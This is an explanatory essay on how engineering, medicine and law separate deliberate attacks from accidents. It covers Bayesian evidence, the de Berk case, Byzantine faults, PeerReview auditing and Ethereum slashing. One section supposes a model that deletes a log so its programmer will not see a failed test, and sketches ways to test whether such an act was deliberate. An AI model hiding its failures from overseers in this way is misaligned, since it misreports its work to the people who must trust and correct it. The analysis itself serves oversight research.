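# How other fields tell deliberate attacks from accidental faults, and what carries over to AI

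## Accident, attack and the evidence that separates them

Engineers, doctors, auditors and courts often have to work out whether something went wrong by accident or was caused deliberately. When a sensor on a power line reports an impossible voltage, or a hospital ward has a run of deaths, the first evidence can fit either explanation. The answer matters because a worn part needs replacing, but a saboteur will probably try again somewhere else. Each field has developed its own signs for telling the two apart, mostly without reference to the others. Developers of artificial intelligence now face the same question, because the systems they train sometimes do harmful things that no programmer wrote into them.

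### Faults, errors and failures

The most careful vocabulary for this comes from dependability engineering, the branch of computing that studies how systems go wrong. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a *failure* as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of the error. Suppose one digit of a customer's balance changes in a bank's computer. The wrong digit is the error. If it causes the computer to refuse a valid payment, the service has failed; if a routine update overwrites the digit first, no failure occurs. The fault is whatever changed the digit, and the words "adjudged or hypothesized" reflect that someone has to infer it.

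Very different faults can cause the same error. Cosmic rays can disturb a computer's memory. In an example from Avižienis and colleagues, an intruder does the same by heating the memory chips with a hairdryer, hoping the errors will let a program past the security checks.

Their taxonomy sorts faults by eight criteria, which would allow 256 combinations, but they find only 31 of them likely. Natural faults, for instance, have no objective or intent to classify. The taxonomy divides faults that people cause mainly by objective. A fault is malicious if someone introduced it to do harm. Nonmalicious faults are then divided by intent. A programmer who forgets to check the length of an input causes a nondeliberate fault. An engineer who leaves out a protection to save money, or an operator who breaks a procedure to cope with an emergency without realising the damage this may do, causes a deliberate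 but nonmalicious fault. An attack is a malicious fault that comes from outside the system. It usually needs a vulnerability, which is an internal fault that lets the external one do harm. The vulnerability is often an honest mistake, so many failures involve both an accident and an attack.

Some engineers don't distinguish attacks from accidents. Their term *Byzantine fault* covers a machine that behaves incorrectly in any way, whatever the cause. Where the distinction matters, a failure that comes and goes is poor evidence of an attack. According to Avižienis and colleagues, most of the faults that remain in large software are "elusive", meaning that they appear only under rare combinations of conditions and are very hard to reproduce.

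### What an adversary can do

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, described two kinds of opponent in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. Nature may take all of a scientist's skill to understand, but it does not change in response to being understood. A human opponent hides his strategy, bluffs, and switches to another strategy when he notices that someone is beginning to see through it. Wiener concluded that a physicist can tolerate bad days, because nature will not exploit them, while a chess player can lose the game by one mistake.

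Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, collected cases in which such opponents defeated cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which machines check identities and payments. Several of these attacks depend on a choice that an accident could match only by extraordinary luck. When customers stopped paying, satellite broadcasters used to send their decoders a message that disabled the card, and pirates fitted a replacement chip that blocked only this message. A broken chip would have lost other messages as well. In an attack on a log-on procedure, the intruder chooses the moment, starting to log on at about the same time as the legitimate user and swapping the server's two replies. Adversaries can also coordinate. In one scheme for setting up secret keys, two users who agree beforehand on what to send can recover a third user's key. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword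 to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, also stressed that an intelligent opponent tries repeatedly to make things fail at the worst possible time.

A medical case illustrates concealment better than protocols do. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022) recounts how Harold Shipman, an English general practitioner, gave healthy patients lethal doses of sedatives and then altered their medical records to show poor health, so that the murders looked like natural deaths on paper. Other doctors had noticed how many of his patients were dying, but a police investigation in 1998 found too little evidence to charge him. Police built a case against him after learning that the wills of some former patients had been altered, in suspicious circumstances, to leave him their assets.

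### How much a sign is worth

A diagnostic sign is an observable pattern that is more likely under attack than under accident, or the reverse. Its strength is the *likelihood ratio*: the probability of seeing the sign if there was an attack, divided by the probability of seeing it if there was none. How far the sign should move an investigator also depends on the *base rate*, the share of attacks among all failures of that kind before anyone looks at the evidence. Bayes' rule combines the two, most simply in the form of odds:

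posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose that 1 failure in 1,000 is an attack, and that a certain sign appears in half of attacks and 1% of accidents, which makes it 50 times more likely in an attack. Among a million failures, the sign would appear in 500 of the 1,000 attacks and 9,990 of the 999,000 accidents. A failure that shows the sign therefore has about a 4.8% chance of being an attack.

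The sign still raised the probability of an attack nearly fiftyfold, which may well justify a closer look. The ratio would have to be 999 to make attack as likely as accident, and almost 19,000 to make the probability of attack 95%. A second sign of the same strength would bring the odds to 2,500 to 999, or about 71%, but only if the two signs are independent. If one innocent cause, such as a failing clock, tends to produce both, the second sign adds little.

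Attackers can also change the ratio. If they learn of the sign and avoid it nine times out of ten, it will appear in 5% of attacks instead of 50%, the ratio will fall from 50 to 5, and the probability of attack after seeing it will be about 0.5%. A sign that is hard to avoid can therefore be more useful than one with a better record on past cases.

Calculating the lower half of the ratio requires a *null model*, which describes what accidental or honest data would look like. Courts often hear only a *p-value*, the probability, under the null model, of data at least as extreme as those observed. Treating a p-value of one in a million as a one-in-a-million chance of innocence is a mistake that lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. Green and colleagues put the prior odds that any particular health worker is a serial killer on the order of one in millions. Even if a cluster of deaths were a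 million times more probable under murder than under chance, coincidence might still be the more likely explanation.

Selection can also mislead investigators. If 1,000 events fall at random over a year, the chance that a day named in advance has eight or more is below 1%, but the chance that at least one day does is above 93%. An investigator who notices a crowded day and then uses the first figure will underestimate how likely such a day was to occur by chance.

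### The shifts of Lucia de Berk

In 2001 a child died suddenly at the Juliana Children's Hospital in The Hague while the nurse Lucia de Berk was on duty. Colleagues had gossiped about her for months. The hospital looked for earlier deaths and resuscitations during her shifts, and investigators added figures from two wards of the Red Cross Hospital, where she had worked before. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010), in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)*, give the data that reached the court:

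| | Juliana Children's Hospital | Red Cross, ward 41 | Red Cross, ward 42 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All shifts | 1,029 | 366 | 339 | 1,734 |
| De Berk's shifts | 142 | 1 | 58 | 201 |
| All incidents | 8 | 5 | 14 | 27 |
| Incidents in her shifts | 8 | 1 | 5 | 14 |

Henk Elffers, a law psychologist, analysed them for the prosecution. His null model assumed that every shift had the same chance of an incident, whichever nurse was working, and that incidents were independent. Under that model, the probability that all eight incidents on the children's hospital ward would fall in de Berk's 142 shifts, out of 1,029, is about 1 in 9 million. Because suspicion had first arisen on that ward, Elffers multiplied the probability by 27, the number of nurses who worked there. He then multiplied the result by the corresponding probabilities for the two Red Cross wards and got 1 in 342 million. He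 told the court that the figure ruled out chance but did not by itself prove murder. A court sentenced de Berk to life imprisonment in 2003, and in 2004 an appeal court convicted her of seven murders and three attempted murders.

The last multiplication was a plain error. Meester, Collins and colleagues, two of whom had testified for the defence, explained it in *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse* (2008) with an imaginary nurse who works on 100 wards and has an unremarkable record on each, with a p-value of one half. The product of her p-values is smaller than one in a million million million million, so a nurse becomes more suspicious under Elffers' method just by changing jobs. The statistician Ronald Fisher's standard correction turns a product *c* of three p-values into *c*(1 + *L* + *L*²/2), where *L* is the natural logarithm of 1/*c*. Applied to 1 in 342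 million, it gives roughly 1 in 1.6 million. *Statistical Issues in Serial Killer Nurse Cases* (Gill, Fenton and Lagnado, 2021) quotes 1 in 1,000 for this correction, a figure the formula does not yield from Elffers' product. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong instead pooled the three wards, kept the rest of the model, and found 1 in 3.8 million.

Those figures still include, as evidence against de Berk, the data that first drew attention to her. The factor of 27 was meant to allow for this, but Meester and colleagues saw no reason to consider only the nurses on one ward, since the same coincidence could have happened to any nurse in the hospital, or in the Netherlands. They preferred to leave out the children's hospital and test only the Red Cross wards, correcting for two shifts missing from the original table. The probability was then 0.0038 with the wards pooled and 0.022, or about 1 in 45,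 with a separate incident rate for each ward.

The largest change came from dropping the assumption that nurses are interchangeable. Nurses decide when to call a doctor, and an attentive nurse may notice and record an emergency that a colleague would have left for the next shift. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong let each nurse have her own incident rate, drawn from an exponential distribution around the average. A nurse with the average rate would expect 3.13 incidents in 201 shifts, and the probability that a nurse with a randomly drawn rate has 14 or more is (3.13/4.13)¹⁴, or 1 in 49. They call this variation between nurses modest, but that is not obvious, because it implies that in two out of three randomly chosen pairs, one nurse has at least twice the other's rate. They had no measurements of real nurses to support the assumed distribution. The 1 in 49 figure shows how strongly the answer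 depends on the null model, and it would be a mistake to take it for the true probability.

All these calculations are based on the table, which was unreliable. The people who compiled it knew whom they were looking for and relied partly on memory. They left out incidents from other nurses' shifts. One incident they first attributed to de Berk no longer counted as an incident once it turned out to have happened during her holiday. Some medical experts classed deaths as suspicious because she had been present. If the compilers overlooked four incidents in the 887 shifts at the children's hospital when de Berk was absent, the probability for that ward rises from 1 in 9 million to 1 in 30,000. If they overlooked eight, it rises to about 1 in 1,900. Green and colleagues conclude that the overall probability may have been as high as 1 in 25.

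The appeal court took one or two murders as proved by medical evidence and inferred the others from the improbability of so many incidents in one nurse's shifts, though it wrote that statistical calculation had played no part in its verdict. The econometrician Aart de Vos tried to combine all the evidence using Bayes' rule. He started from a prior probability of 1 in 100,000 and used likelihood ratios of 50 for toxic substances in two patients' blood, 7,000 for the number of incidents, 5 for an ambiguous diary entry and ½ for the absence of a confession. The posterior odds were 8.75 to 1, a probability of guilt near 90%. Meester and colleagues objected that nobody could justify such numbers. The objection is fair, but the calculation shows how much depended on the toxicology, because setting that factor to 1 lowers the probability to about 15%. The toxicological argument in the case that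 had prompted the investigation later collapsed, and in 2010 the judges at a retrial acquitted de Berk, saying that medical errors had shortened the patients' lives.

Shipman's altered records were a different kind of evidence. Natural deaths hardly ever involve falsified records, so the likelihood ratio is high whatever one assumes about normal death rates. Green and colleagues advise investigators to treat a statistical cluster as a reason to look for such evidence, and to count it in the suspect's favour if a thorough search finds none.

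### Three explanations for a model's bad act

A large language model is a program that generates text using billions of numerical settings. An automatic training procedure, rather than an engineer, chooses these settings. It adjusts them repeatedly, at first so that the model predicts existing text better, and later so that its answers and actions earn higher scores. The finished model writes text one piece at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same request can produce different results. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Models with access to tools can also run programs, edit files and use websites. Developers study models through evaluations, in which they give a model set tasks, often in a staged environment, and record what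 it does.

Suppose a model working on software deletes a log file it was instructed to keep. One explanation is random error. An unlucky sample early in the run led to the deletion, and on other runs the model keeps the file or makes some unrelated mistake. Another is a systematic error learned in training. Perhaps the scoring rewarded tidy folders, and the model now deletes leftover files on nearly every run, whatever they contain. Researchers can express the balance between these two kinds of error in terms of variance and bias. The remaining explanation is that the log recorded a failed test, and the model deleted it so that the programmer would not find out.

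Frequency alone will not separate these explanations. A model that chooses an act for its effect may do so in only one run in fifty, because its output is partly random. A learned habit may also appear only under a rare combination of circumstances, as some faults in ordinary software do. Asking whether training caused the behaviour does not help either, because training would be the cause of either the tidying habit or a tendency to hide failures.

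A model's act is *deliberate*, in a sense that observers can test, to the extent that it varies with the model's information about what the act would achieve. If a model deletes a log to hide a failure, it should leave the log alone when the log records a success. It should have less reason to delete the log after learning that the programmer already has a copy, and if it cannot delete the log, it should tend to try another way of hiding the result, such as editing the entry. We would expect none of this if the model were only tidying up out of habit. Developers can often check by rerunning the model with the contents of the log changed, whereas investigators could not rerun de Berk's shifts with a different nurse on duty.

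This definition leaves open whether the model is conscious of anything. Wiener similarly described the machines of his day by feedback, the adjustment of future conduct by past performance, and set aside words such as "life" and "soul" as question-begging. The drawback of the definition is that it makes deliberateness a matter of degree, since even a thermostat responds to the results of what it does, in one narrow respect. A trained model might also have learned to delete any file containing the word "failed", which would pass the simplest version of the test without any regard to consequences. The changes therefore have to include situations in which the usual cue appears without the actual effect, or the effect without the cue.

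As in the taxonomy of Avižienis and colleagues, a deliberate act here need not be malicious. A model that deletes the log because the disk is full and the job needs space has acted deliberately and broken its instructions, but it resembles an operator who violates a procedure to get through an emergency. It would count as an adversary only if it chose its actions in order to cause a failure and could change them in response to whoever is looking.

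## Byzantine and crash faults: what a network can prove about a faulty machine

Many services run on several computers so that they keep working when one fails. The computers hold copies of the same data, or repeat the same calculation, and compare results over a network. Their designers ask how badly a faulty machine could behave, and choose a protocol (a set of rules for exchanging messages) that can cope. They rarely try to work out whether the machine has broken down or come under someone's control. The mildest common assumption is that faulty machines have *crash faults*, meaning that they stop and send nothing more. The most pessimistic is that they have *Byzantine faults*, which cover any incorrect behaviour, including *equivocation* (sending contradictory statements to different machines).

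### Why three machines cannot agree

Byzantine faults take their name from a puzzle in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, who are camped around an enemy city and can communicate only by messenger. Some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. The loyal ones need a procedure that ensures that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent. In a computer system, the commander might be a sensor and the lieutenants the processors that read it. Healthy processors can outvote a faulty one only if they all start from the same reading.

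If one of three generals is a traitor, the two loyal ones cannot be sure of acting together. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants, Anna and Boris, to attack. Boris is a traitor and tells Anna that his order was to retreat. Anna must attack, because her commander is loyal. Now suppose Boris is loyal and the commander is the traitor. The commander sends "attack" to Anna and "retreat" to Boris, who truthfully tells Anna that his order was to retreat. Anna has received exactly the same messages as before, so she must attack again. By the same reasoning, Boris must follow his order to retreat despite Anna's contrary report, so the two loyal lieutenants do different things. More rounds of messages would not help, since a traitor can keep repeating the same lie. Lamport and colleagues show that even agreeing on a time of attack to within ten minutes is just as hard.

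Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what the commander ordered, then follows the majority of the three orders he has heard. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant hears the true order twice and a false one once. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they all have the same three orders and reach the same decision.

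Coping with *f* traitors takes at least 3*f* + 1 generals. The proof shows that if fewer were enough, three generals could cope with one traitor, which is impossible. For example, if six generals could cope with two traitors, three generals could use the same procedure, with each playing the parts of two of the six. A single traitor among the three would control only two parts, so the procedure would still work. The number of messages in the method of Lamport and colleagues also grows quickly. Its last round alone takes 6 messages among four generals with one traitor, and 120 among seven with two.

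Crash faults take fewer machines to tolerate than Byzantine faults. A protocol that has to survive *f* crashes among *n* machines cannot wait for more than *n* − *f* of them to reply. To prevent conflicting decisions, any two groups of that size must share at least one machine, which has a record of the earlier decision. Two such groups share at least *n* − 2*f* machines, so *n* must be at least 2*f* + 1, which makes each group a majority. If *f* machines may also send false replies, the groups must share at least *f* + 1 machines to guarantee that one of them is correct, which raises the minimum *n* to 3*f* + 1. Surviving three Byzantine faults therefore takes ten machines, compared with seven for three crashes.

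Digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check, change the result for the three generals. If the treacherous commander signs "attack" for Anna and "retreat" for Boris, they can exchange the signed orders. Both then have contradictory orders that only the commander could have signed, so they know he is a traitor and can apply the same fallback rule, such as retreating. Neither can misreport what the commander sent. With signatures, loyal generals can reach agreement however many traitors there are, as long as messages arrive within a known time. If messages can take arbitrarily long, the argument about overlapping groups still applies, and a protocol needs 3*f* + 1 machines even with signatures.

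### Contradictory messages without a liar

The definition of a Byzantine fault doesn't mention intent, so equivocation counts whether it is deliberate or accidental. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) gives both malicious attacks and software errors as reasons for needing its protocol, because either can make a machine behave arbitrarily. Equivocation still sounds like the work of an adversary, and the story of the generals encourages that reading. Lamport later explained that he told the problem as a story to attract attention, having seen how famous a less important problem about dining philosophers had become.

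Hardware can produce contradictory messages with no person involved. NASA's *Test Stories* describes a case from 13 May 2008, when a space shuttle was taking on propellant for mission STS-124. One of its four main computers began to disagree with the other three. Three seconds later another computer disagreed with all the rest, and during troubleshooting the remaining two began to disagree with each other. All four computers were working properly. The fault was a cracked diode in a unit that sent data to all of them. As the crack opened, the diode began to act as a capacitor, and some pulses on the shared line became too small for some receivers to detect. The receivers differed slightly in sensitivity, so the computer with the least sensitive receiver lost the data first. Four computers are enough to tolerate one Byzantine fault, but the shuttle's software was not designed to handle such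 faults correctly, even though its developers knew of this class of error and had written the software specifically for it.

In a laboratory test some decades earlier, a technician had fitted the wrong resistors to the end of a shuttle data line. Signals reflected off them and formed a standing wave, which split the four computers two against two. Researchers later fired heavy ions at a communication chip designed for cars. The damage was random, but it repeatedly made chips transmit slightly too early or too late. Receivers with fast clocks accepted an early message while those with slow clocks rejected it, and the network's membership rules then stopped the two groups from communicating. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality* (Driscoll, Hall and colleagues, 2003) recounts incidents in an airliner's flight controls that nearly got every aircraft of that type grounded.

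Ordinary checksums, which are extra digits calculated from a message to reveal damage, do not always catch such faults. *reconsidering cyclic redundancy checks crc* (2009) works through an example that Driscoll and colleagues had named "Schrödinger's CRC". A transmitter sends an eleven-bit message and five check bits, but three of the sixteen bits come out halfway between 0 and 1. One receiver reads all three as 0 and another reads them all as 1. In both cases the check bits happen to match the message, so the receivers accept different messages as valid.

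Intent does matter to the design of signatures. To guard against random malfunctions, Lamport and colleagues suggest multiplying the message by a secret odd number and keeping the remainder after division by *P*, a large power of two. A malfunctioning processor that does not hold the secret number has about a 1 in *P* chance of producing the right value. This would not stop a deliberate forger, because anyone able to check such a signature could work out the secret number from it, so guarding against malice takes cryptography. Cryptographic signatures also help with diagnosis. A message damaged on the way, as on the shuttle, would fail the check and the receiver would discard it, so two contradictory messages with valid signatures point to a fault in the machine that holds the key rather than in the line.

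That machine may still have an accidental defect. In *silent data corruption*, a processor calculates a wrong result and reports no error. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) describes processor cores at Google that passed the manufacturer's tests but occasionally gave wrong answers. Google and Facebook (now Meta) were each finding a few such cores per several thousand machines.

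Later measurements at Google confirm that the problem is common. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* that about 5,000 in every million chips have manufacturing defects that factory tests miss, at least ten times the industry's target. About 1,000 in every million silently corrupt data. That second rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across eleven computing platforms, with no clear improvement in newer generations, although older platforms had had more time to reveal defects. In tests of known bad processors, the median rate was one wrong output about every 1,200 hours of checking. AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train AI models, had a similar rate. *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026) notes that Meta, Google and Alibaba still see such errors in production.

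Judging by these figures, a single wrong result is weak evidence of an attack. A company with 100,000 chips would have about 100 that corrupt data. If none had been removed and each erred at the median rate, the company would get about two wrong results a day without any attacker. A bad chip tends to err again, which helps to distinguish it from a passing disturbance such as a cosmic ray. But it may not err every time it runs the same program, because its voltage, temperature and internal state vary. An intruder on one machine could also cause repeated errors there. Mitra and colleagues report that confirming a defect can take experts several months, and that programmers often search their own code for a bug that does not exist. When Google sent selected chips back to the manufacturers, they could not reproduce the problem in 36% of them.

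### Missing messages and wrong messages

On 2 November 2020 a network switch at Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, partly failed for six minutes. *A Byzantine failure in the real world*, by Lianza and Snook, traces how this disrupted the company's control systems for more than six and a half hours. Three machines kept a shared record of settings, and the fault cut the connection between one of them and the group's leader, though both could still reach the third. The first machine therefore kept calling elections and voting for itself, while the third kept voting for the existing leader. The group could not record anything new during these elections. Other software could not confirm that two databases were healthy, so it promoted their backup copies. A defect in that software then forced a rebuild of all the remaining copies, and one overloaded database did not recover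 until the evening.

Lianza and Snook called this a Byzantine fault because the machines had conflicting views of which of them were working. Other engineers objected, and their correction was accepted in a postscript. Messages had gone missing, which is an *omission fault*, but no machine had sent a false one. A *commission fault* occurs when a machine sends a message, or a combination of messages, that a correct machine would never send. The distinction matters when collecting evidence, because a missing message leaves nothing to examine.

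If a monitor declares a machine dead after ten seconds of silence and message delays have no upper limit, a healthy machine's reply could arrive after eleven. At ten seconds the monitor cannot tell a dead machine from a slow one, so it must either risk a false alarm or keep waiting. A longer deadline only postpones the problem. Lamport and colleagues explain that a time-out can be reliable if there is a maximum time for preparing and delivering a message and the two clocks agree to within a known margin. If preparation and delivery take at most 2 seconds and the clocks differ by at most half a second, a healthy machine's message due at noon will arrive by 2.5 seconds past noon on the receiver's clock. The designers of an aircraft's internal network can enforce such limits, but nobody can guarantee them across the internet.

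A wrong message can be evidence at any time if its sender signed it. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) gives the example of a server with ten units of storage to allocate. The server grants eight units to one client and, before that client has released any, grants five to another. Each reply looks correct on its own. Once the clients compare the signed replies, they can prove that the server is faulty, because no correct server would have sent both.

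*The Fault Detection Problem* (Haeberlen and Kuznetsov, 2009) shows which faults correct machines can detect in this way on a network that eventually delivers every message, with no limit on the delay. Detection means that at least one correct machine eventually accuses a faulty suspect permanently, and that no correct machine permanently accuses another correct machine. The results fall into four classes. Message overhead is the number of messages that correct machines may have to send for each message of the original protocol, where *N* is the number of machines and up to *f* are faulty.

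| Kind of fault | What the correct machines can establish | Cost of detection | Cost if all correct machines must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-observable | Nothing, since all they see fits a run without faults | Impossible | Impossible |
| Ambiguous | Some machine is faulty, but perhaps none of the suspects | Impossible | Impossible |
| Omission | A suspect did not send or accept a required message | 3*f* + 4 | (*N* − 1)² |
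| Commission | The suspects sent messages that correct machines would never send | *f* + 2 | *f* + 2 |

In an example of the ambiguous class, two machines each send a number from 1 to 10 to an adder, which reports the sum to a fourth machine. If the fourth machine receives 23, at least one of the other three is faulty. But if the only suspects are the two that supplied the numbers, the fourth machine cannot show that either is faulty, because the adder may have made the mistake. The proof that faults in both undetectable classes cannot be detected compares two runs that look the same to the observers. The detector must accuse a suspect in the first run, where one is faulty, but not in the second, where all the suspects are correct. No detector can meet both requirements, because it has the same information in each run.

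Detecting omissions also takes more messages than detecting commission faults, because silence is weak evidence. With ten machines, five of which may be faulty, detecting commission faults takes up to 7 messages for each original one. Detecting omissions takes up to 19, or 81 if all correct machines must reach the same verdict. A commission fault comes with a proof that one machine can pass to another, whereas a suspicion about a missing message may prove groundless when the message arrives, and in the worst case the machines have to update one another after every message. The figure of 81 applies only when roughly half the machines or more may be faulty, since a majority known to be correct could settle the matter for everyone with fewer messages.

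### How PeerReview gathers proof

PeerReview is a working system built on these ideas. It attaches to an existing program, such as a file server, and is designed so that a faulty machine either leaves proof of its fault or falls under lasting suspicion. Each machine has a secret signing key and a set of *witnesses*, other machines that check its behavior.

The process begins with a log. Every machine records all the messages it sends and receives, in order, and computes a *hash* for each entry. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and in practice nobody can find different data with the same one. PeerReview includes the previous entry's hash in the calculation:

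*h*ₖ = *H*(*h*ₖ₋₁ ‖ *s*ₖ ‖ *t*ₖ ‖ *H*(*c*ₖ))

Here *H* is the hash function, *s*ₖ is the entry's number, *t*ₖ is its type, *c*ₖ is its content, and ‖ joins items end to end. Changing an old entry would change every later hash, so when a machine signs the number and hash of its latest entry, it commits itself to everything in the log up to that point.

Machines exchange these signed commitments with every message. The sender logs the message and attaches a commitment that covers the new entry. The receiver checks the signature, logs the message, and sends back an acknowledgement with its own commitment. Each now has proof that the other recorded the exchange, so neither can later leave the message out of its log. A machine also cannot invent an incoming message, because the entry would lack the sender's signature.

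A dishonest operator could still keep two logs and show them to different clients. To detect this, each machine forwards the commitments it receives to the witnesses of the machine that signed them. A witness takes the earliest and latest commitments it has from a machine and asks that machine for all the log entries between them. If the entries do not form a single chain that contains all the other commitments, the witness has proof of a fault.

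The witness then audits the log's contents. It starts its own copy of the correct program, the *reference implementation*, from a saved state in the log, feeds in the recorded inputs, and compares the outputs with those in the log. The storage server that promised thirteen units when it had only ten would fail one of these checks. If it recorded both grants in one log, the replay would show that a correct server would have held back the second. If it kept a separate log for each client, its commitments would not form a single chain.

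The server could also refuse to hand over its log, or ignore a message. Another machine then sends it a challenge through the witnesses, with enough evidence to show that a correct machine could answer. Until an answer arrives, other machines list the silent one as *suspected*. A machine that was only slow can return to *trusted* by answering. The verdict *exposed* is permanent and requires proof that any correct machine can check. Correct machines are never exposed, and any suspicion of them eventually ends.

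Haeberlen and colleagues tested PeerReview on an email service that spread its data over many users' machines. Three faulty machines, which held the main copies of one item, answered every request for it with a false reply that it did not exist. PeerReview exposed them after their first false reply, even though the machine that had stored the item and the one that requested it were never online at the same time. In a video-streaming test with 100 clients, one client forwarded none of the video, and the others cut it off. When the client instead forwarded video only after its witnesses challenged it, it received most of the stream but had to send more data than an honest client.

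The overhead was substantial, at least on the computers of 2007. Signing and checking raised the time for an empty request on a local network from 0.08 to 1.6 milliseconds, a delay few people would notice over the internet. When each file server had two witnesses, its capacity fell to about a third, because it also had to repeat the work of two others. Postponing the audits restored nearly all the capacity during short bursts. On the email service, five witnesses per machine raised network traffic from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second.

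Much of the overhead comes from guaranteeing that every fault is detected. In a network of 1,000 machines of which up to 100 may be faulty, each machine needs 100 witnesses to guarantee that it or at least one of them is correct. If the designers accept a 1 in 1,000 chance that some machine has only faulty witnesses, the formula in *PeerReview* gives just six. This weaker guarantee may let a fault go unnoticed, but it doesn't cause false accusations.

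### What the proof assumes

An *exposed* verdict proves that a machine was faulty, but the fault may have been an accident. Suppose a disk fails and an operator restores a server from the previous night's backup. The server resumes its log at an old entry and signs new entries under numbers it has already used. The witnesses would find a forked log, just as they would if the operator had deliberately kept two logs. Similar accidents can trigger the penalties that Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, imposes on validators that sign contradictory messages. The log can help investigators look for a motive, because it records which messages were wrong and who received them. Three machines that wrongly report that the same item doesn't exist may be working together, but they may also be running the same buggy program.

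Proving a fault depends on a specification of correct behaviour, which PeerReview takes from the reference implementation. If the reference program contains a mistake, a machine that makes the same mistake passes the audit. A machine can also follow the specification and still behave in ways its designers did not want. Haeberlen and colleagues imagine a storage network that lets users choose how much space to contribute. A user who contributes nothing and stores files on everyone else's machines has broken no rule, so the audit finds no fault unless the designers require a minimum contribution.

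PeerReview also needs stable identities. If an operator could easily obtain a new name and key, an exposed machine could rejoin the network the next day with a clean record. Some authority or procedure therefore has to tie each key to one machine and prevent operators from creating identities at will.

The logs must record enough to reveal the fault. PeerReview can detect a fault only after it has affected a message that reaches a correct machine, and two faulty machines can hide what passes between them. Witnesses also cannot check what a machine observes in the outside world. If a weather station records a light breeze as a gale, its log will replay perfectly, and only other stations or a satellite image could reveal the error. Because other machines can read the log, designers have to keep passwords and private data out of the audited part of the program, so faults in the code that handles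 them may escape the audit.

A difference between the log and the replay proves a fault only if replay is deterministic, meaning that the same starting state and inputs always produce the same outputs. Programmers can often make replay deterministic by recording the time of each event and the starting values of any random-number generators. Haeberlen and colleagues also had to change 467 lines of the Linux operating system for their file server, partly because Linux's file system chose at random where to put data. Replaying an AI model from a saved point, as investigators did with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in 2026, usually produces a range of outputs, so a single mismatch with the original run does not prove a fault.

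## Ethereum's penalties for validators that contradict themselves

Like PeerReview, the cryptocurrency network Ethereum uses signed contradictions as evidence. In a penalty called *slashing*, its software fines any participant that signs two conflicting messages, without anyone reviewing the case first. The fine is small for an isolated offence, but can take the participant's whole deposit if many others offend within the same few weeks. Ethereum's designers assumed that attackers have to act together, while honest mistakes mostly happen one at a time.

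### What a validator signs

Ethereum records transactions in a chain of blocks. A *validator* is an account whose owner has deposited at least 32 ETH, the network's currency, as a *stake* and runs software that signs messages with the account's secret key. In each 12-second slot, one validator proposes a new block. Each validator also votes once per *epoch*, a period of 32 slots. It votes for the latest block it accepts and for two checkpoints at the boundaries between epochs: a *source*, which already has enough support, and a later *target*, which the validator wants to add after the source. Once validators with two-thirds of the stake have backed a block with these votes, it becomes final, and the network should never reverse it.

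A validator commits a slashable offence if it signs two different blocks for the same slot, two different votes with the same target epoch, or two votes, one of which surrounds the other. One vote surrounds another if its source is earlier and its target is later, according to *Part 3* of the Eth2 Book, an online manual by Benjamin Edgington. For example, a vote from epoch 10 to epoch 13 surrounds a vote from 11 to 12. The validator has voted for checkpoint 12 with checkpoint 11 as the source, and has also voted for a chain that may contain neither.

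All of these are commission faults, so the two signed messages prove the offence to anyone who has them. A block proposer earns a small reward for including them in a block, and the network then fines and removes the offender. *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) found that about 81% of slashings came within ten slots (two minutes) of the offence.

A block needs the support of two-thirds of the stake to become final, so if two conflicting blocks both become final, validators with at least one-third of the stake must have backed both. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) defines this property as *accountable safety*, meaning that a breach produces cryptographic proof against a minimum number of violators, and honest validators have only a negligible chance of being implicated.

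A validator that only goes offline loses far less. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Validators Hold Record 43.8 Million Ether as Yield Falls* (2026) gives the total stake at the end of September 2026. At that total, a 32-ETH validator loses about 0.0014 ETH for each day offline, plus the rewards it would have earned. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, explained in Ethereum's *Serenity Design Rationale* that the aim was to build a reliable system out of unreliable parts, which meant tolerating ordinary outages. But if so many validators are offline that new blocks stop becoming final, the penalty grows every epoch, and an offline validator loses about 1% of its stake in 2.6 days and half in 21 days.

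### How the penalty grows with company

Eighteen days after slashing a validator, Ethereum charges it a *correlation penalty*:

correlation penalty = *B* × min(1, 3*S*/*T*)

Here *B* is the validator's stake, *S* is all the stake slashed from 18 days before its own slashing to 18 days after, and *T* is the total stake on the network. The factor of 3 makes the penalty reach 100% when a third of the total stake has been slashed, the minimum needed to attack finality.

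Buterin gave several reasons for this design. A validator that contradicts itself does serious harm only if many others do so at the same time, and an isolated failure is likely to be an honest mistake. The rule also favours small operators and discourages everyone from joining the largest one, because a large company's thousands of validators may all fail together. Only the point about honest mistakes concerns intent, and the other reasons would justify the rule even if every offence were an accident.

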